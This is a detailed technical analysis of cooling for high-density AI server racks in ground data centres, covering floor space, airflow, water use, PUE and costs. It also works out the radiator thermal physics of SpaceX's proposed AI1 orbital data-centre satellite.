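The table shows the building filled with each of four types of rack: an ordinary rack at 7.8 kW, Meta's Catalina at 49.2 kW, the GB300 at 140 kW and Vera Rubin at its faster setting of 227 kW.

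| | Conventional | Catalina | GB300 | Vera Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racks | 1,280 | 200, plus 400 radiator cabinets | 71 | 44 |
| Floor, with aisles | 1,750 m² | 820 m² | 97 m² | 60 m² |
| Heat left to the room's air | 10 MW | 10 MW | 1.3 MW | 0.3–0.6 MW |
| Air to move each second | 750 m³ | 750 m³ | 96 m³ | 23–46 m³ |
| Water piped to the racks, per minute | none | none | 12,500 litres | 13,700 litres |

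Each cabinet is 60 cm wide and 107 cm deep and takes up about 1.4 square metres, including its share of the 1.2-metre aisles. The air warms by 11 °C and the water by 10 °C.

The conventional racks would cover nearly seven tennis courts, and the Vera Rubin racks less than a quarter of one. Coolant distribution units would add at least nine cabinets to either of the last two columns. The denser racks don't save space outdoors, because the same heat still has to leave the site. ASHRAE notes that dry coolers need more ground than cooling towers of the same capacity, so an operator with a smaller hall may need more outdoor space if it uses dry coolers.

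Moving 750 cubic metres of air per second at 5 metres per second takes a total opening of 150 square metres, equal to a wall 5 metres high and 30 metres long. The Catalina hall needs the same airflow and opening. The GB300 hall needs about an eighth as much, although *Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of data centres' demands on public water systems, puts the share of heat that air removes from liquid-cooled AI racks at 20 per cent or more. At 20 per cent, the room's air would have to remove 2 MW instead of 1.3 MW. The Vera Rubin hall needs only as much air handling as 40 to 80 ordinary racks.

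A main pipe 36 cm across can carry the water for the GB300 racks. An air-cooled hall with room air handlers has a water loop of similar capacity, but its pipes stop at the edge of the room. In a liquid-cooled hall, the pipes run to every rack, so ASHRAE recommends automatic shut-off valves for each zone, moisture-sensing cables under the racks, and trenches or sloping floors to drain spills.

The weight of the racks also affects the choice of floor. If an ordinary rack weighs about 665 kg (24 servers of 20 kg each in a 185 kg cabinet), the conventional racks weigh 850 tonnes in total and the GB300 racks only 107 tonnes. Per square metre of hall, though, the GB300 racks weigh more than twice as much. ASHRAE reports that most 50 MW machine-learning sites use reinforced concrete slabs instead of raised floors. A hall that moves an eighth as much air also needs less space under the floor.

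### When the cooling stops

The metal in a rack absorbs heat for a while after the cooling fails. Warming one kilogram of steel by 1 °C takes about 500 joules. At that rate, the 665 kg conventional rack, which gives off 7.8 kW, warms by 10 °C in about seven minutes. A GB300 rack weighs 1.5 tonnes but gives off 140 kW, so it warms by 10 °C in 54 seconds. A Vera Rubin rack of the same weight takes 33 seconds.

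These times are overestimates because they assume that all the metal warms together. The chips heat up first, and the liquid around them can become too hot in half a minute or less. The air in the room adds little time. A conventional hall with a 4-metre ceiling holds about 8 tonnes of air, and 10 MW would warm it by more than 1 °C per second if nothing else absorbed the heat.

A tank of cool water and battery-powered pumps can keep the racks cool for a while if the main cooling stops. Ten minutes of cooling for 10 MW takes 143 cubic metres if the water warms by 10 °C, and one minute takes 14. A dry cooler also recovers faster than a chiller after a power cut because it needs only fans and pumps, while a large chiller can take several minutes to restart. If the water still gets too warm, the chips slow down and eventually switch off, so the usual result is lost work rather than ruined hardware.

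### A year's electricity for one rack

A rack's yearly energy is its average power multiplied by 8,760 hours. The conventional rack in the next table holds 24 servers at 20 per cent utilisation. The machine-learning racks train for 80 per cent of the year and sit idle for the rest. Catalina draws its full 49.2 kW when training and perhaps 9 kW when idle. The figures for the other three use the shares of rated power that Latif and colleagues measured on their H100 server, 78 per cent when training language models and 18 per cent when idle.

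| Rack | Average power | Energy per year |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional, 24 servers | 7.5 kW | 66 MWh |
| Four H100 servers | 27 kW | 235 MWh |
| Catalina | 41 kW | 360 MWh |
| GB300 | 92 kW | 810 MWh |
| Vera Rubin, 227 kW setting | 150 kW | 1,310 MWh |

The last two rows are the least certain, since a newer rack may idle or train at a different share of its rating. Even so, a GB300 rack draws 12 times as much power as an ordinary rack when averages are compared, and 8 times as much when maximums are compared, because 24 busy servers draw 17 kW. The common but exaggerated factor of 18 comes from dividing the GB300 rack's maximum of 140 kW by 7.8 kW, which is close to an average for an ordinary rack.

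The International Energy Agency's (IEA) *The AI and energy nexus continues to evolve rapidly* projects that by 2027 one rack could have the peak demand of 65 households and give off as much heat as 30 gas boilers. Thirty 20 kW boilers produce 600 kW, so the comparison fits Nvidia's planned Kyber rack, not the racks on sale in 2026. The household figure assumes a peak of about 9 kW per home. Homes draw far less on average over a year. Figures in the IEA's *Energy demand from AI* imply that an American household uses about 12 MWh annually. By that measure, a GB300 rack already uses as much electricity as 67 households.

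### What the building adds

If the computers draw a steady 10 MW, they use 87.6 GWh a year. The next table shows how much electricity the rest of the building uses at four PUE values, and what it costs at ASHRAE's 10 US cents per kWh.

| PUE | Where the figure comes from | Overhead | Per year | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.52 | 2026 survey average | 5.2 MW | 45.6 GWh | $4.6 million |
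| 1.45 | Average of respondents' largest sites | 4.5 MW | 39.4 GWh | $3.9 million |
| 1.30 | Good recent buildings | 3.0 MW | 26.3 GWh | $2.6 million |
| 1.10 | Liquid-cooled GB200 site with dry coolers | 1.0 MW | 8.8 GWh | $0.9 million |

The first three values are from Donnellan and colleagues, who found that recent buildings routinely reach 1.3 or lower where the design and climate allow cooling by outdoor air or evaporation. The last value is from ASHRAE. At 1.52, the conventional rack above needs another 34 MWh a year for overhead. A GB300 rack at 1.10 needs 81 MWh for overhead, which is more in total but far less per unit of computing.

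Most of the overhead is cooling, but some is electricity lost in transformers and backup batteries. The IEA puts cooling at about 7 per cent of total electricity in efficient hyperscale sites, the very large data centres run by cloud companies, and over 30 per cent in less efficient company data centres. At 30 per cent, cooling would take 4.6 MW of the average building's 15.2 MW, leaving 0.6 MW of overhead for everything else.

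The survey average gives a small server room the same weight as a giant campus. The global average is lower when weighted by electricity use. The International Institute of Refrigeration's *AI set to drive doubling of electricity demand from data centres* cites an IEA projection that this weighted average will fall from 1.41 to 1.29, saving around 90 TWh. That saving is consistent with the IEA's forecast that data centres will use 945 TWh in 2030, since the same computing at a PUE of 1.41 would need 88 TWh more.

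Donnellan and colleagues expect the average across sites to fall only slowly. More than a quarter of their respondents work in data centres over 15 years old, and high equipment prices encourage operators to keep old buildings running. Much of the new construction is also in subtropical and desert regions, where cooling without refrigeration is harder.

ASHRAE gives two savings figures for a 50 MW liquid-cooled site, $13.2 million a year and "over $4 million". The larger compares a PUE of 1.10 with one of 1.40 and assumes the machines run at full load all year. The smaller corresponds to a PUE difference of only 0.09, about the gain over an already efficient air-cooled site. Scaled to 10 MW, the savings would be $2.6 million and $0.8 million.

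### How server fans flatter the ratio

Because server fans count as computing equipment, PUE understates the cooling overhead of designs that rely more on them. If the 10 MW consists of air-cooled H100 servers whose fans take 15 per cent of the power, a building with a PUE of 1.30 draws 13 MW, but only 8.5 MW reaches the electronics. That is 1.53 MW of electricity for each megawatt of useful power. At a liquid-cooled site with a PUE of 1.10, where fans use 1 per cent of the computing load, the figure is 1.11 MW. Counting fans as cooling therefore widens the gap between the two sites from 0.20 to 0.42.

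A smaller computing load raises the PUE, but even ASHRAE gets this wrong. It says liquid cooling cuts computing power by up to 7 to 10 per cent because fans run slower, and adds that this lowers the PUE further.

ASHRAE describes the same effect when a company moves its work onto fewer servers. If the average building retired 2 MW of underused machines without changing its cooling, its total draw would fall from 15.2 to 13.2 MW and its PUE would worsen from 1.52 to 1.65.

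### Water or electricity

Evaporative cooling uses very little electricity but consumes about 1.5 litres of water for each kilowatt-hour of heat removed. Operators who avoid it usually use more electricity instead, according to an IEA statement reported in EconoTimes' *AI Data Center Cooling Forces a Trade-Off Between Power and Water* (2026). Rystad Energy's *Tech Thirst* estimates that dry cooling saves about 2.15 litres of water per kilowatt-hour of computing but needs an extra 0.30 to 0.74 kWh of electricity.

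For the 10 MW building, that would save 188 million litres of water a year and use 26 to 65 GWh more electricity. The upper figure exceeds the average building's entire overhead, so it must describe sites that rely heavily on chillers to make cold water or cold air. Racks that accept liquid at 45 °C avoid most of the extra electricity use. ASHRAE's dry-cooled site has a total overhead of 0.10 kWh per kilowatt-hour of computing, a third of Rystad's lower estimate for the extra electricity.

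Generating the extra electricity for dry cooling can also use water. By Rystad's figures, dry cooling stops saving water overall once power stations consume more than a threshold of 2.9 to 7.2 litres per kilowatt-hour, depending on the site. Coal and nuclear stations with cooling towers evaporate roughly 2 to 3 litres per kilowatt-hour, and wind and solar farms almost none. In a region that depends on coal or nuclear power, a dry-cooled site with a threshold near 2.9 litres could save very little water.

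The trade-off between water and electricity is greatest on hot days. Han and colleagues cite a Louisiana campus where, when the regional grid is under most strain, evaporative cooling cuts electricity demand by 25 to 35 per cent compared with dry cooling. If the 10 MW building draws 12 MW with evaporative cooling, it would draw 16 to 18.5 MW with dry cooling. The extra 4 to 6.5 MW works out to 0.40 to 0.65 kWh per kilowatt-hour of computing, well inside Rystad's range.

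Water use is also concentrated on those days. Removing 12 MW by evaporation takes about 430 cubic metres of water a day. Data centres evaporate roughly three quarters of the water they take in, according to Han and colleagues, so the building would draw about 580 cubic metres (150,000 US gallons) a day. Han and colleagues also found that a site's water use on its peak day is often six times its daily average and sometimes more than ten times. A site with modest annual use can therefore need more water on its peak day than a small town's pipes can supply. In Newton County, Georgia, a representative of the water authority said "we just don't have the water" when one developer asked for 6 million gallons a day.

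Han and colleagues value new water capacity at roughly $10 million to $40 million per million gallons a day, which makes this building's share worth $1.5 million to $6 million. They suggest that operators cool with water when the grid is short of power and switch to dry cooling when the water system is short of capacity, which requires paying for both kinds of equipment.

Published water figures need checking before use. *Ways to minimise water use related to AI operations*, on the OECD's AI policy site, gives 2.4 gallons per kilowatt-hour for an Arizona data centre in summer. That is 9 litres, six times what evaporation requires, so the unit was probably meant to be litres. *Reviewing fleet average onsite water and infrastructure energy efficiency*, which Amazon Web Services paid for, reviewed the twenty largest operators and found that seven publish no water-efficiency figure. Among those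 that do, Amazon's figure was the lowest, followed by Meta's.

Arup, an engineering consultancy, cites an IEA estimate that data centres worldwide consume 560 billion litres of water a year, rising to 1,200 billion by 2030. Dividing these totals by the IEA's electricity figures gives about 1.3 litres per kilowatt-hour in both years, so water use is projected to grow about as fast as electricity use. The totals probably include water used at power stations.

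### Meta's cancelled buildings

Choosing the wrong building can cost an operator far more than a year's electricity. In late 2022 Meta cancelled several data-centre projects and changed to a new design. Meta (2023) reported a charge of $1.34 billion for the abandoned data-centre assets, about a third of the $4.2 billion it spent on restructuring that quarter and 4 per cent of its capital spending for the year.

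Meta also lowered its forecast of 2023 capital spending from $34–37 billion to $30–33 billion. It said the cut came from spending less on construction as it moved to a cheaper design that could house both machine-learning and ordinary computing. According to TechRadar's *Meta is making some big changes to its data center plans*, the finance chief, Susan Li, called the new architecture "more flexible" about workloads.

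Meta did not say how much of the $1.34 billion charge came from cooling that would not have suited newer machines. It was also cutting costs generally that quarter, laying off 11,000 people and closing several offices, so the full charge is best read as an upper limit on the cooling-related part. Three years later, despite the redesign, Meta was still putting GB200 racks into its older air-cooled buildings.

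### Refitting an old hall or building a new one

A refit keeps the parts of a data centre that take longest to obtain, especially the grid connection, and usually the shell, the generators and the chillers. It has to replace much of what lies between them and the racks. Circuits built for 8 kW racks cannot feed 140 kW ones, the floor may not bear their weight, and the water pipes stop at the wall instead of reaching the racks. ASHRAE warns that power and cooling work poorly when added as afterthoughts, but it also describes an existing supercomputing hall that gained warm-water cooling for new tenants without a full rebuild.

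Published prices for whole refits are scarce and vary with the state of the building, but the savings are easier to estimate. Cutting the PUE from 1.40 to 1.10 on a steady 10 MW saves 26 GWh a year, worth $2.6 million. Electricity savings alone would therefore repay a refit costing up to about $13 million, or $1.3 million per megawatt, within five years.

The case is stronger where power is scarce. A building with a 14 MW supply can run 10 MW of computers at a PUE of 1.40 and 12.7 MW at 1.10. The extra 2.7 MW is enough for twelve more Vera Rubin racks, if the operator can afford them.

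The price of the outdoor plant is less settled. ASHRAE says that dry coolers can cost three to four times as much to install as wet towers, but Chu and colleagues give both the same price. If a tower costs their $0.2 million per megawatt, a dry cooler at ASHRAE's ratio costs more than the $0.5 million chiller it replaces, so any saving has to come from lower electricity bills. Buying dry coolers is even harder to justify for an operator who already owns working chillers. Using those chillers to supply warmer water to the new racks saves some electricity without any new outdoor plant.

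Refitting also leaves much of the floor unused. Seventy-one GB300 racks would take up about 6 per cent of the hall that held 1,280 conventional racks, and the operator could not fill the rest without more power. Catalina's 600 cabinets would take up nearly half the hall, need no pipes to the racks and spread the weight over more of the floor. Catalina therefore suits an old building better than one might expect from its high cabinet count.

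Operators that rent space to others have the least freedom, because they have to cool whatever their customers install, from 5 kW racks to 140 kW ones, often in the same hall. A company that designs its own servers and buildings can match them to each other.

A new building takes 24 to 36 months by ordinary methods, according to ASHRAE, or 16 to 20 if factories make the power and cooling modules while crews prepare the site. Nvidia's racks rose from 120 to 227 kW in about two years, so a hall designed for one generation of racks may house the next when it opens.

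## One machine-learning rack in orbit

SpaceX plans to put machine-learning computers in orbit, roughly one rack to a satellite. *STARMIND*, SpaceX's page on the project, describes a first model, AI1, that supplies its computers with 120 kW on average and 150 kW at peak. That is about what a GB300 rack draws. The satellite unfolds to 70 metres across and 20 metres high. Solar panels generate its electricity, nearly all of which turns into heat. AI1 has up to 110 square metres of radiators to give off that heat as infrared radiation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's first-gen orbital data center craft spans wider than a Boeing*.

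A radiator area of 110 square metres is either about right or far too small, depending mainly on whether the panels radiate from one face or both.

### Why a vacuum leaves only radiation

A satellite has no air or water around it to take up its heat. TechBriefly's *nvidia unveils space computing platforms for orbital data centers* (2026) quotes Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang: "In space, there's no convection, there's just radiation." Liquid can still carry heat from the chips to radiator panels, much as it carries heat away from the chips in a liquid-cooled rack, but the panels must then emit that heat as infrared radiation.

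Every object gives off radiation, and hotter objects give off much more. Angeris (2026), in *Cooling in space*, explains the rule that governs the amount, the Stefan–Boltzmann law:

heat radiated per second = emissivity × σ × area × temperature⁴

The temperature is in kelvin (degrees Celsius plus 273), and σ is a constant, 5.67 × 10⁻⁸ watts per square metre per kelvin to the fourth power. Emissivity, a number from 0 to 1, is the radiation a surface emits as a fraction of what a perfect emitter would emit at the same temperature. *Orbital Data Centers* (Turyshev, 2026), a study from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, gives 0.8 to 0.95 for spacecraft radiators and uses 0.9.

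At 45 °C (318 K) and an emissivity of 0.9, one square metre of surface radiates 523 W. A flat panel that radiates from both faces emits twice that, about 1 kW per square metre of panel.

### AI1's radiator: 67 °C or 131 °C

Dividing the heat by the radiating area and solving the law for temperature gives how hot a radiator must run. If both faces of AI1's 110 square metres radiate, each of the 220 square metres has to shed 682 W when the computers draw 150 kW, which takes a temperature of 340 K, or 67 °C. If 110 square metres is the total radiating area, each square metre has to shed 1,364 W, which takes 404 K, or 131 °C. These figures ignore any heat the panels absorb.

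| Power of the computers | Both faces radiate (220 m²) | One face radiates (110 m²) |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kW | 48 °C | 109 °C |
| 150 kW | 67 °C | 131 °C |

Much of the public dispute about AI1 is over this factor of two. People who count only one face of the radiator conclude that the satellite would overheat its chips, since modern GPUs slow down at around 83 to 85 °C, while counting both faces gives a radiator temperature that is high but workable.

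SpaceX's page does not give the radiator's area, number of faces or operating temperature, and says only that heat "radiates freely" into space. Tom's Hardware and TechSpot (2026) both give an area of 110 square metres and describe backup pumping loops and shielding against micrometeoroids, but neither gives the number of faces. When critics asked about heat in March, Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, pointed to the company's fleet of more than 10,000 Starlink communications satellites.

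The two-faced reading is much more likely. A panel that unfolds from a satellite has two exposed sides, and covering one would waste half its radiating area. Under the one-faced reading, the radiator would be at 131 °C and the chips at 80 °C, so the system would also need a heat pump. Moving 150 kW of heat from coolant at 60 °C to that radiator would take at least 32 kW of electricity in theory and perhaps twice as much in practice, all of which the radiator would also have to shed as heat.

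### Heat from the Sun and the Earth

A radiator also absorbs heat. Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?* (2026), an analysis of the engineering and the costs, lists direct sunlight, sunlight reflected from the Earth, and the Earth's own infrared. It assumes a white paint that absorbs only 9 per cent of sunlight but has an emissivity of 0.92. For each square metre of panel facing the Sun, that works out as follows:

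| Source | Strength | Share that reaches the panel | Share absorbed | Heat absorbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sunlight | 1,366 W | all | 9% | 123 W |
| Sunlight reflected from the Earth | 410 W | a quarter | 9% | 9 W |
| The Earth's infrared | 232 W | a quarter | 92% | 53 W |
| Total | | | | 185 W |

Forethought's total is 137 W because its formula also applies the 9 per cent to the Earth's infrared. That total is too low, since white paint reflects visible light well but absorbs infrared as readily as it emits it. With the correction, a panel at 20 °C sheds 585 W per square metre instead of 633 W. It therefore has to be about 8 per cent larger, which hardly affects the group's conclusions.

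The direction the radiators face matters more than the choice of paint. AI1 will fly in a sun-synchronous orbit, which can follow the line between day and night so that the solar panels stay in almost constant sunlight. If the radiators are edge-on to the Sun, they avoid direct sunlight, the largest item in the table. Both faces may then be exposed to the Earth, which would double the other two items to about 125 W.

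AI1's two-sided radiator runs at 74 to 78 °C at peak load and 57 to 61 °C at average load, assuming it absorbs 125 to 185 W of heat per square metre. If ageing lowered the coating's emissivity from 0.9 to 0.8, the radiator would run about 10 °C hotter at peak load.

### How much radiator each rack would need

Nvidia designed the Vera Rubin rack for coolant that arrives at 45 °C, which makes that a natural temperature for comparing racks. The next table gives the area of two-faced panel, in square metres, that would shed the heat of four racks described earlier:

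| Rack | 45 °C, no absorbed heat | 45 °C, in sunlight | 65 °C, no absorbed heat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly used conventional servers, 5 kW | 5 | 6 | 4 |
| Meta's Catalina, 49 kW | 47 | 57 | 37 |
| GB300, 140 kW | 134 | 163 | 105 |
| Vera Rubin, 227 kW | 217 | 264 | 170 |

A conventional rack would need a radiator about the size of a large rug, while a Vera Rubin rack in sunlight would need one the size of a tennis court. The GB300 rack covers 0.64 square metres of floor, and its radiator at 45 °C would have about 200 times that area.

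These areas are lower limits, because the coolant must be warmer than the panel for heat to flow between them. AI1's 110 square metres is less than a GB300 rack needs at 45 °C and slightly more than the rack needs at 65 °C, so SpaceX has probably chosen to run its coolant hotter than racks on the ground do.

### What hotter coolant saves, and what it costs the chips

Raising the radiator temperature from 45 to 65 °C cuts the radiator area by 22 per cent. Larger increases save more. Turyshev calculates that a radiator at 400 K (127 °C) has 59 per cent of the mass of one at 350 K (77 °C).

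The chips limit how hot the coolant can get, because it has to stay cooler than they are. Forethought estimates that coolant usually runs 15 to 25 °C below the chip temperature and that its practical maximum is 40 to 60 °C.

Hotter coolant allows a smaller radiator but limits how much power each chip can use. With Vera Rubin's cold plates, which have a thermal resistance of 0.017 °C per watt, a 2,300 W chip runs about 40 °C hotter than its coolant, or about 85 °C with coolant at 45 °C. With coolant at 65 °C, the chip has to drop to about 1,150 W to stay at 85 °C. Using the same total power would then require twice as many GPUs, for a radiator only about a fifth smaller. Hot chips also waste more power as leakage current and wear out sooner, and nobody can replace them in orbit.

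A radiator sized for full load is far too large when the computers idle. If AI1's computers idled at 18 per cent of 150 kW, the share measured on an H100 server, the two-faced panels would settle at −52 °C with no absorbed heat and about −18 °C in sunlight. Water would freeze in the pipes at either temperature, which fits TechSpot's suggestion that the coolant will be something else, probably ammonia.

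The pumps need little power. SpaceX says that its satellites cut the electricity used for cooling by an order of magnitude, since they have no chillers, cooling towers or fans. Forethought puts cooling at 7 to 10 per cent of electricity use at the most efficient operators on the ground, and a tenth of that share would be about 1 kW for AI1. Pushing coolant through a GB300 rack takes 0.4 to 0.8 kW, so SpaceX's claim is plausible if the piping out to the panels is short.

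### Turyshev's one-megawatt model

Turyshev works through a satellite with 1 MW of computing, as a way to show how the parts scale and not as a design anyone should build. Its radiators run at 350 K. The formula for their area is

radiator area = total heat ÷ (emissivity × view factor × σ × temperature⁴ − absorbed heat)

The view factor, 0.85 here, allows for parts of the satellite that block the panel's view of cold space. Without absorbed heat, each square metre sheds 651 W, so 1 MW needs about 1,500 square metres. The base case adds 25 per cent to the heat for power conversion, pumps, pointing and communications, and subtracts 150 W from what each square metre sheds to account for absorbed heat. It therefore needs 1,250,000 ÷ (651 − 150), or about 2,500 square metres.

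The formula has no factor of two, so it gives the total emitting surface. Panels that radiate from both faces would need half as much area, about 770 square metres in the ideal case and 1,250 in the base case. Comparing Turyshev's 2,500 square metres directly with AI1's 110 therefore makes SpaceX's radiator look twice as undersized as it is.

Scaled to 120 kW, the base case requires 300 square metres of emitting surface, but AI1 has at most 220, counting both faces. Under all of Turyshev's assumptions, AI1's radiator would run at about 99 °C at its average load, which is too hot for the chips. This is hotter than the 57 to 61 °C calculated above because Turyshev's assumptions include 25 per cent extra heat, the blocked view, and 300 W of absorbed heat per square metre of two-faced panel instead of 125 to 185 W.

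SpaceX could do better than each of those assumptions. Good pointing reduces the absorbed heat, and some of the extra heat arises in parts that can radiate it themselves. But the design leaves a smaller margin for error than a planner on the ground would accept.

Turyshev's solar panels are larger than the radiators in any case, at 5,640 square metres for 1 MW.

### The International Space Station's radiators

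The nearest existing example is the International Space Station. Its main radiators reject about 70 kW across 422 square metres, according to figures from the analysis firm SemiAnalysis cited by Tom's Hardware. That is 166 W per square metre. AI1 would need to reject 1,364 W per square metre at peak, about eight times as much.

Most of the gap comes from temperature. Forethought reports that the station's ammonia leaves the radiators at about −40 °C, because the system was built to keep people comfortable, not to cool chips. At −40 °C the two faces of a panel emit about 300 W per square metre, and absorbed heat offsets much of that. At 67 °C they emit 4.5 times as much, so absorbed heat offsets a much smaller share.

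The station's radiators are more useful for estimating mass than area. They reject about 13 W per kilogram. At that rate, cooling 150 kW would take 11.5 tonnes of radiator, more than five times SpaceX's figure for the mass of a complete AI1 satellite.

### Radiator mass

Launch costs depend on mass, so engineers compare radiators by kilograms per kilowatt. The estimates vary widely:

| Radiator | Mass per kilowatt | Share of the satellite's mass |
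|---|---|---|
| International Space Station | 77 kg | |
| Turyshev's base case, 77 °C | 12.5 kg | 21–37% |
| Carbon-composite panels that NASA tested on the ground | about 11 kg | |
| Forethought's cautious case, 20 °C | 5.7 kg | 13% |
| Forethought's middle case, 40 °C | 2.8 kg | 8% |

Turyshev assumes 5 kg per square metre of emitting surface, including pipes, supports and protection against punctures. If the 5 kg instead covered a square metre of panel that emits from both faces, the base case would drop to about 6 kg per kilowatt, close to Forethought's cautious figure. So the difference between counting faces and counting panels also explains much of the apparent disagreement about mass. In the most pessimistic estimates Forethought found, radiators make up 60 per cent of a satellite's mass.

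SpaceX's claim for the whole satellite is harder to match. The company gives 70 kW per ton, or about 14 kg per kilowatt, including computers, solar panels, radiators, propulsion and structure. Turyshev's total is 34 to 59 kg per kilowatt, and Forethought's percentages imply 35 to 44. In Turyshev's base case, the solar panels alone weigh 17 kg per kilowatt.

At 70 kW per ton, a 150 kW satellite weighs about 2.1 tonnes. Forethought's lightweight panels, at 2.4 to 3.6 kg per square metre, would put AI1's radiators at 260 to 400 kg, and Turyshev's figure of 5 kg per square metre would put them at 550 kg. These radiators would take up 12 to 26 per cent of the satellite's mass. Forethought infers about 90 W per kilogram from NASA's panel tests, which at 150 kW comes to 1.7 tonnes and would leave 0.4 tonnes for the rest of the satellite. SpaceX is therefore counting on radiators that reject much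 more heat per kilogram than those NASA has tested, although running them hotter helps.

### Is cooling the obstacle?

Forethought came to think that heat is a manageable problem for data centres in orbit, though it began its analysis with the common view that heat might rule them out. Radiators make up 4.5 per cent of the total cost in its cautious case and about 2 per cent in its middle case. Forethought finds that this is less than data centres on the ground spend on cooling over a comparable period. Angeris started with the same doubt and also concluded that cooling is doable.

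Whether cooling could be cheaper in orbit than on the ground depends on the price of a launch. Forethought estimates that cooling on the ground costs about $3 billion per gigawatt, or $3,000 per kilowatt. At today's launch price of roughly $1,500 per kilogram, launching the radiator in its cautious case would cost about $8,600 per kilowatt, not counting the radiator itself. Launch alone would cost less than cooling on the ground only if the price fell below about $525 per kilogram. Forethought assumes $250 in its cautious case and $100 in its middle case, which would require SpaceX's Starship rocket to become reusable. As of early 2026, SpaceX had flown Starship eleven times but had never reused the upper stage.

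Forethought also estimates that, at a launch price of $250 per kilogram, radiators no better than the space station's would add more than $8 billion per gigawatt. That is optimistic, because it seems to assume that the station's radiators run at 20 °C or warmer. At their actual 13 W per kilogram, a gigawatt of radiators would weigh 77,000 tonnes and cost $19 billion to launch.

Turyshev is more sceptical, mostly about total mass rather than heat. Buildings, power and cooling on the ground cost $10,000 to $40,000 per kilowatt. A satellite weighing 40 kg per kilowatt can compete only if launch and construction together cost no more than $250 to $1,000 per kilogram. The listed price of a Falcon 9 launch alone is 3.4 to 13.5 times higher. If AI1 weighs 14 kg per kilowatt, the limit rises to between $700 and $2,800 per kilogram, which is still below the Falcon 9 price.

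The strongest argument for Forethought's position is that physics allows a radiator of this size. But no one has flown one this light at anything near this power, and its mass directly affects the launch cost. Cooling in orbit is therefore better described as an expense than as a barrier, and the size of that expense is still uncertain by a factor of four or more.

### Leaks and debris

A large radiator full of liquid is also a large target. Turyshev models punctures with the usual formula for rare random events:

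chance of no puncture = e^(−rate × area × time)

The expected number of holes is proportional to the radiator's area. If, for illustration, a 110 square metre radiator had a 10 per cent chance of a puncture over five years, a 2,500 square metre radiator would have a 91 per cent chance. Turyshev concludes that large radiators need many separate sections with valves between them, so that one hole does not drain the whole system. The valves, sensors and duplicate pipes add mass.

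AI1's small size helps here. It also limits the loss from a failed satellite to 120 kW, whereas a failed coolant distribution unit on the ground can stop eight racks.

Forethought considers debris a modest threat and cites Starlink's record of no confirmed failures from debris strikes in about 27,000 satellite-years. That record is encouraging, but Starlink's communications satellites shed far less heat than AI1. By Forethought's figures, even the newest Starlink design has a solar array of about 50 kW, a third of AI1's peak.

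Crowding is a bigger worry than any single hit. On 25 November 2026 or shortly before, the US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) authorised up to a million satellites for SpaceX's Starmind constellation. Szondy (2026) gives their altitudes as 500 to 1,002 km in *FCC greenlights SpaceX's million-strong orbital data center constellation*. A million AI1 satellites would have a combined radiator area of 110 square kilometres. GeekRadar's *SpaceX can put data centers in orbit* (2026) reports that SpaceX must still give the FCC a debris plan for orbits above 600 km, which covers four of its six altitude bands. Dead satellites take much longer to fall from those heights because the air is thinner. SpaceX gave AI1's altitude as 600 km, right at that boundary.

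Repairs are impossible for now. Forethought assumes that 9 per cent of the chips fail each year, in line with Meta's experience on the ground, which leaves 62 per cent working after five years. The radiators and solar panels that served the failed chips stay in orbit, underused.

### What has flown

The hardware in orbit so far is much smaller. Starcloud-1, a 60 kg test satellite that the startup Starcloud launched in 2025, carries one H100. That GPU is rated at up to 700 W, so at 45 °C it needs about 0.7 square metres of two-sided radiator. The satellite weighs about 86 kg per kilowatt of GPU, six times AI1's target. It is evidence that a data-centre GPU can work in orbit, but a radiator that size doesn't test any of the difficulties of a 110 square metre one that has to unfold and carry liquid.

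Starcloud has also announced a larger successor, Starcloud-2. The company's long-term plan is a station with a central spine, to which rockets would deliver computing modules of about 40 MW each. At 45 °C, each module would need at least 38,000 square metres of radiator panel emitting heat from both sides, an area larger than five football pitches. Forethought found the company's published cost estimates too optimistic. In China, the Three-Body Computing Constellation has launched 12 satellites and run Alibaba's Qwen3 language model on them.

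In November 2025, Google announced Project Suncatcher, which would fly satellites carrying TPUs in formation, within about a kilometre of one another so that they could use fast optical links. The project was still a proposal when Forethought wrote about it in May 2026. Google tested a TPU in a proton beam and saw no permanent failures at about 20 times the radiation dose expected over five years in orbit.

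AI1 is closer to production, though none has flown. SpaceX is building a factory in Bastrop, Texas, and says it could start deploying thousands of satellites in late 2027. The licence allows until 2033 for the first deployment, according to Aviation Week's *FCC Greenlights SpaceX Plan For Orbital Data Centers*.

### Fitting a Vera Rubin rack to AI1's radiator

On 1 December 2026, Nvidia announced Kyber Galaxy, a computer for these satellites designed with SpaceX. It is not the 600 kW Kyber rack. GeekRadar's *NVIDIA’s Kyber Galaxy fits 72 GPUs into a smaller box* (2026) describes it as a Vera Rubin rack, with the same 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, that Nvidia wants to make a third as heavy and a third as large. A circuit board replaces the cables that link the GPUs. The weight target excludes the satellite's solar panels, radiators and communications equipment. The companies are aiming for a launch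 in 2027.

On the ground, this rack draws 187 kW at its efficient setting and 227 kW at its fast one. AI1's published figures are 120 and 150 kW. With both faces radiating and no absorbed heat, the 110-square-metre radiator would reach 86 °C at 187 kW and 104 °C at 227 kW, so it cannot support either setting.

SpaceX could enlarge the radiator. To keep the panels at 67 °C, the radiator would need an area of 137 square metres at 187 kW and 166 square metres at 227 kW. Szondy writes that the satellites the FCC authorised are 70 to 75 metres in size, so the design may already have grown a little since June.

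SpaceX could also run the GPUs slowly. If the rest of the rack still draws 57 kW, as it does at the efficient setting on the ground, each GPU gets about 870 W at AI1's average power and 1,290 W at AI1's peak, compared with 1,800 W on the ground. Slower chips are easier to cool, and with Vera Rubin's cold plates, an 870 W chip runs 15 °C hotter than its coolant. Coolant at about 60 °C, the radiator's temperature at average load in sunlight, would keep the chips near 75 °C, which is acceptable.

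At peak, the coolant reaches about 75 °C and the chips about 97 °C, well past the point where they slow down. AI1 could therefore hold 150 kW only for short bursts. If a tonne of metal and liquid warms with the coolant, the extra 30 kW raises its temperature by about 1 °C every half minute at first, so a burst could last several minutes before the chips had to slow down.

Nvidia projects up to 3.6 exaflops (3.6 billion billion calculations a second) per satellite in a low-precision number format. GeekRadar notes that this is a peak figure and that the public design notes give no sustained result for a working satellite. With a radiator of 110 square metres, the sustained figure would be considerably lower.
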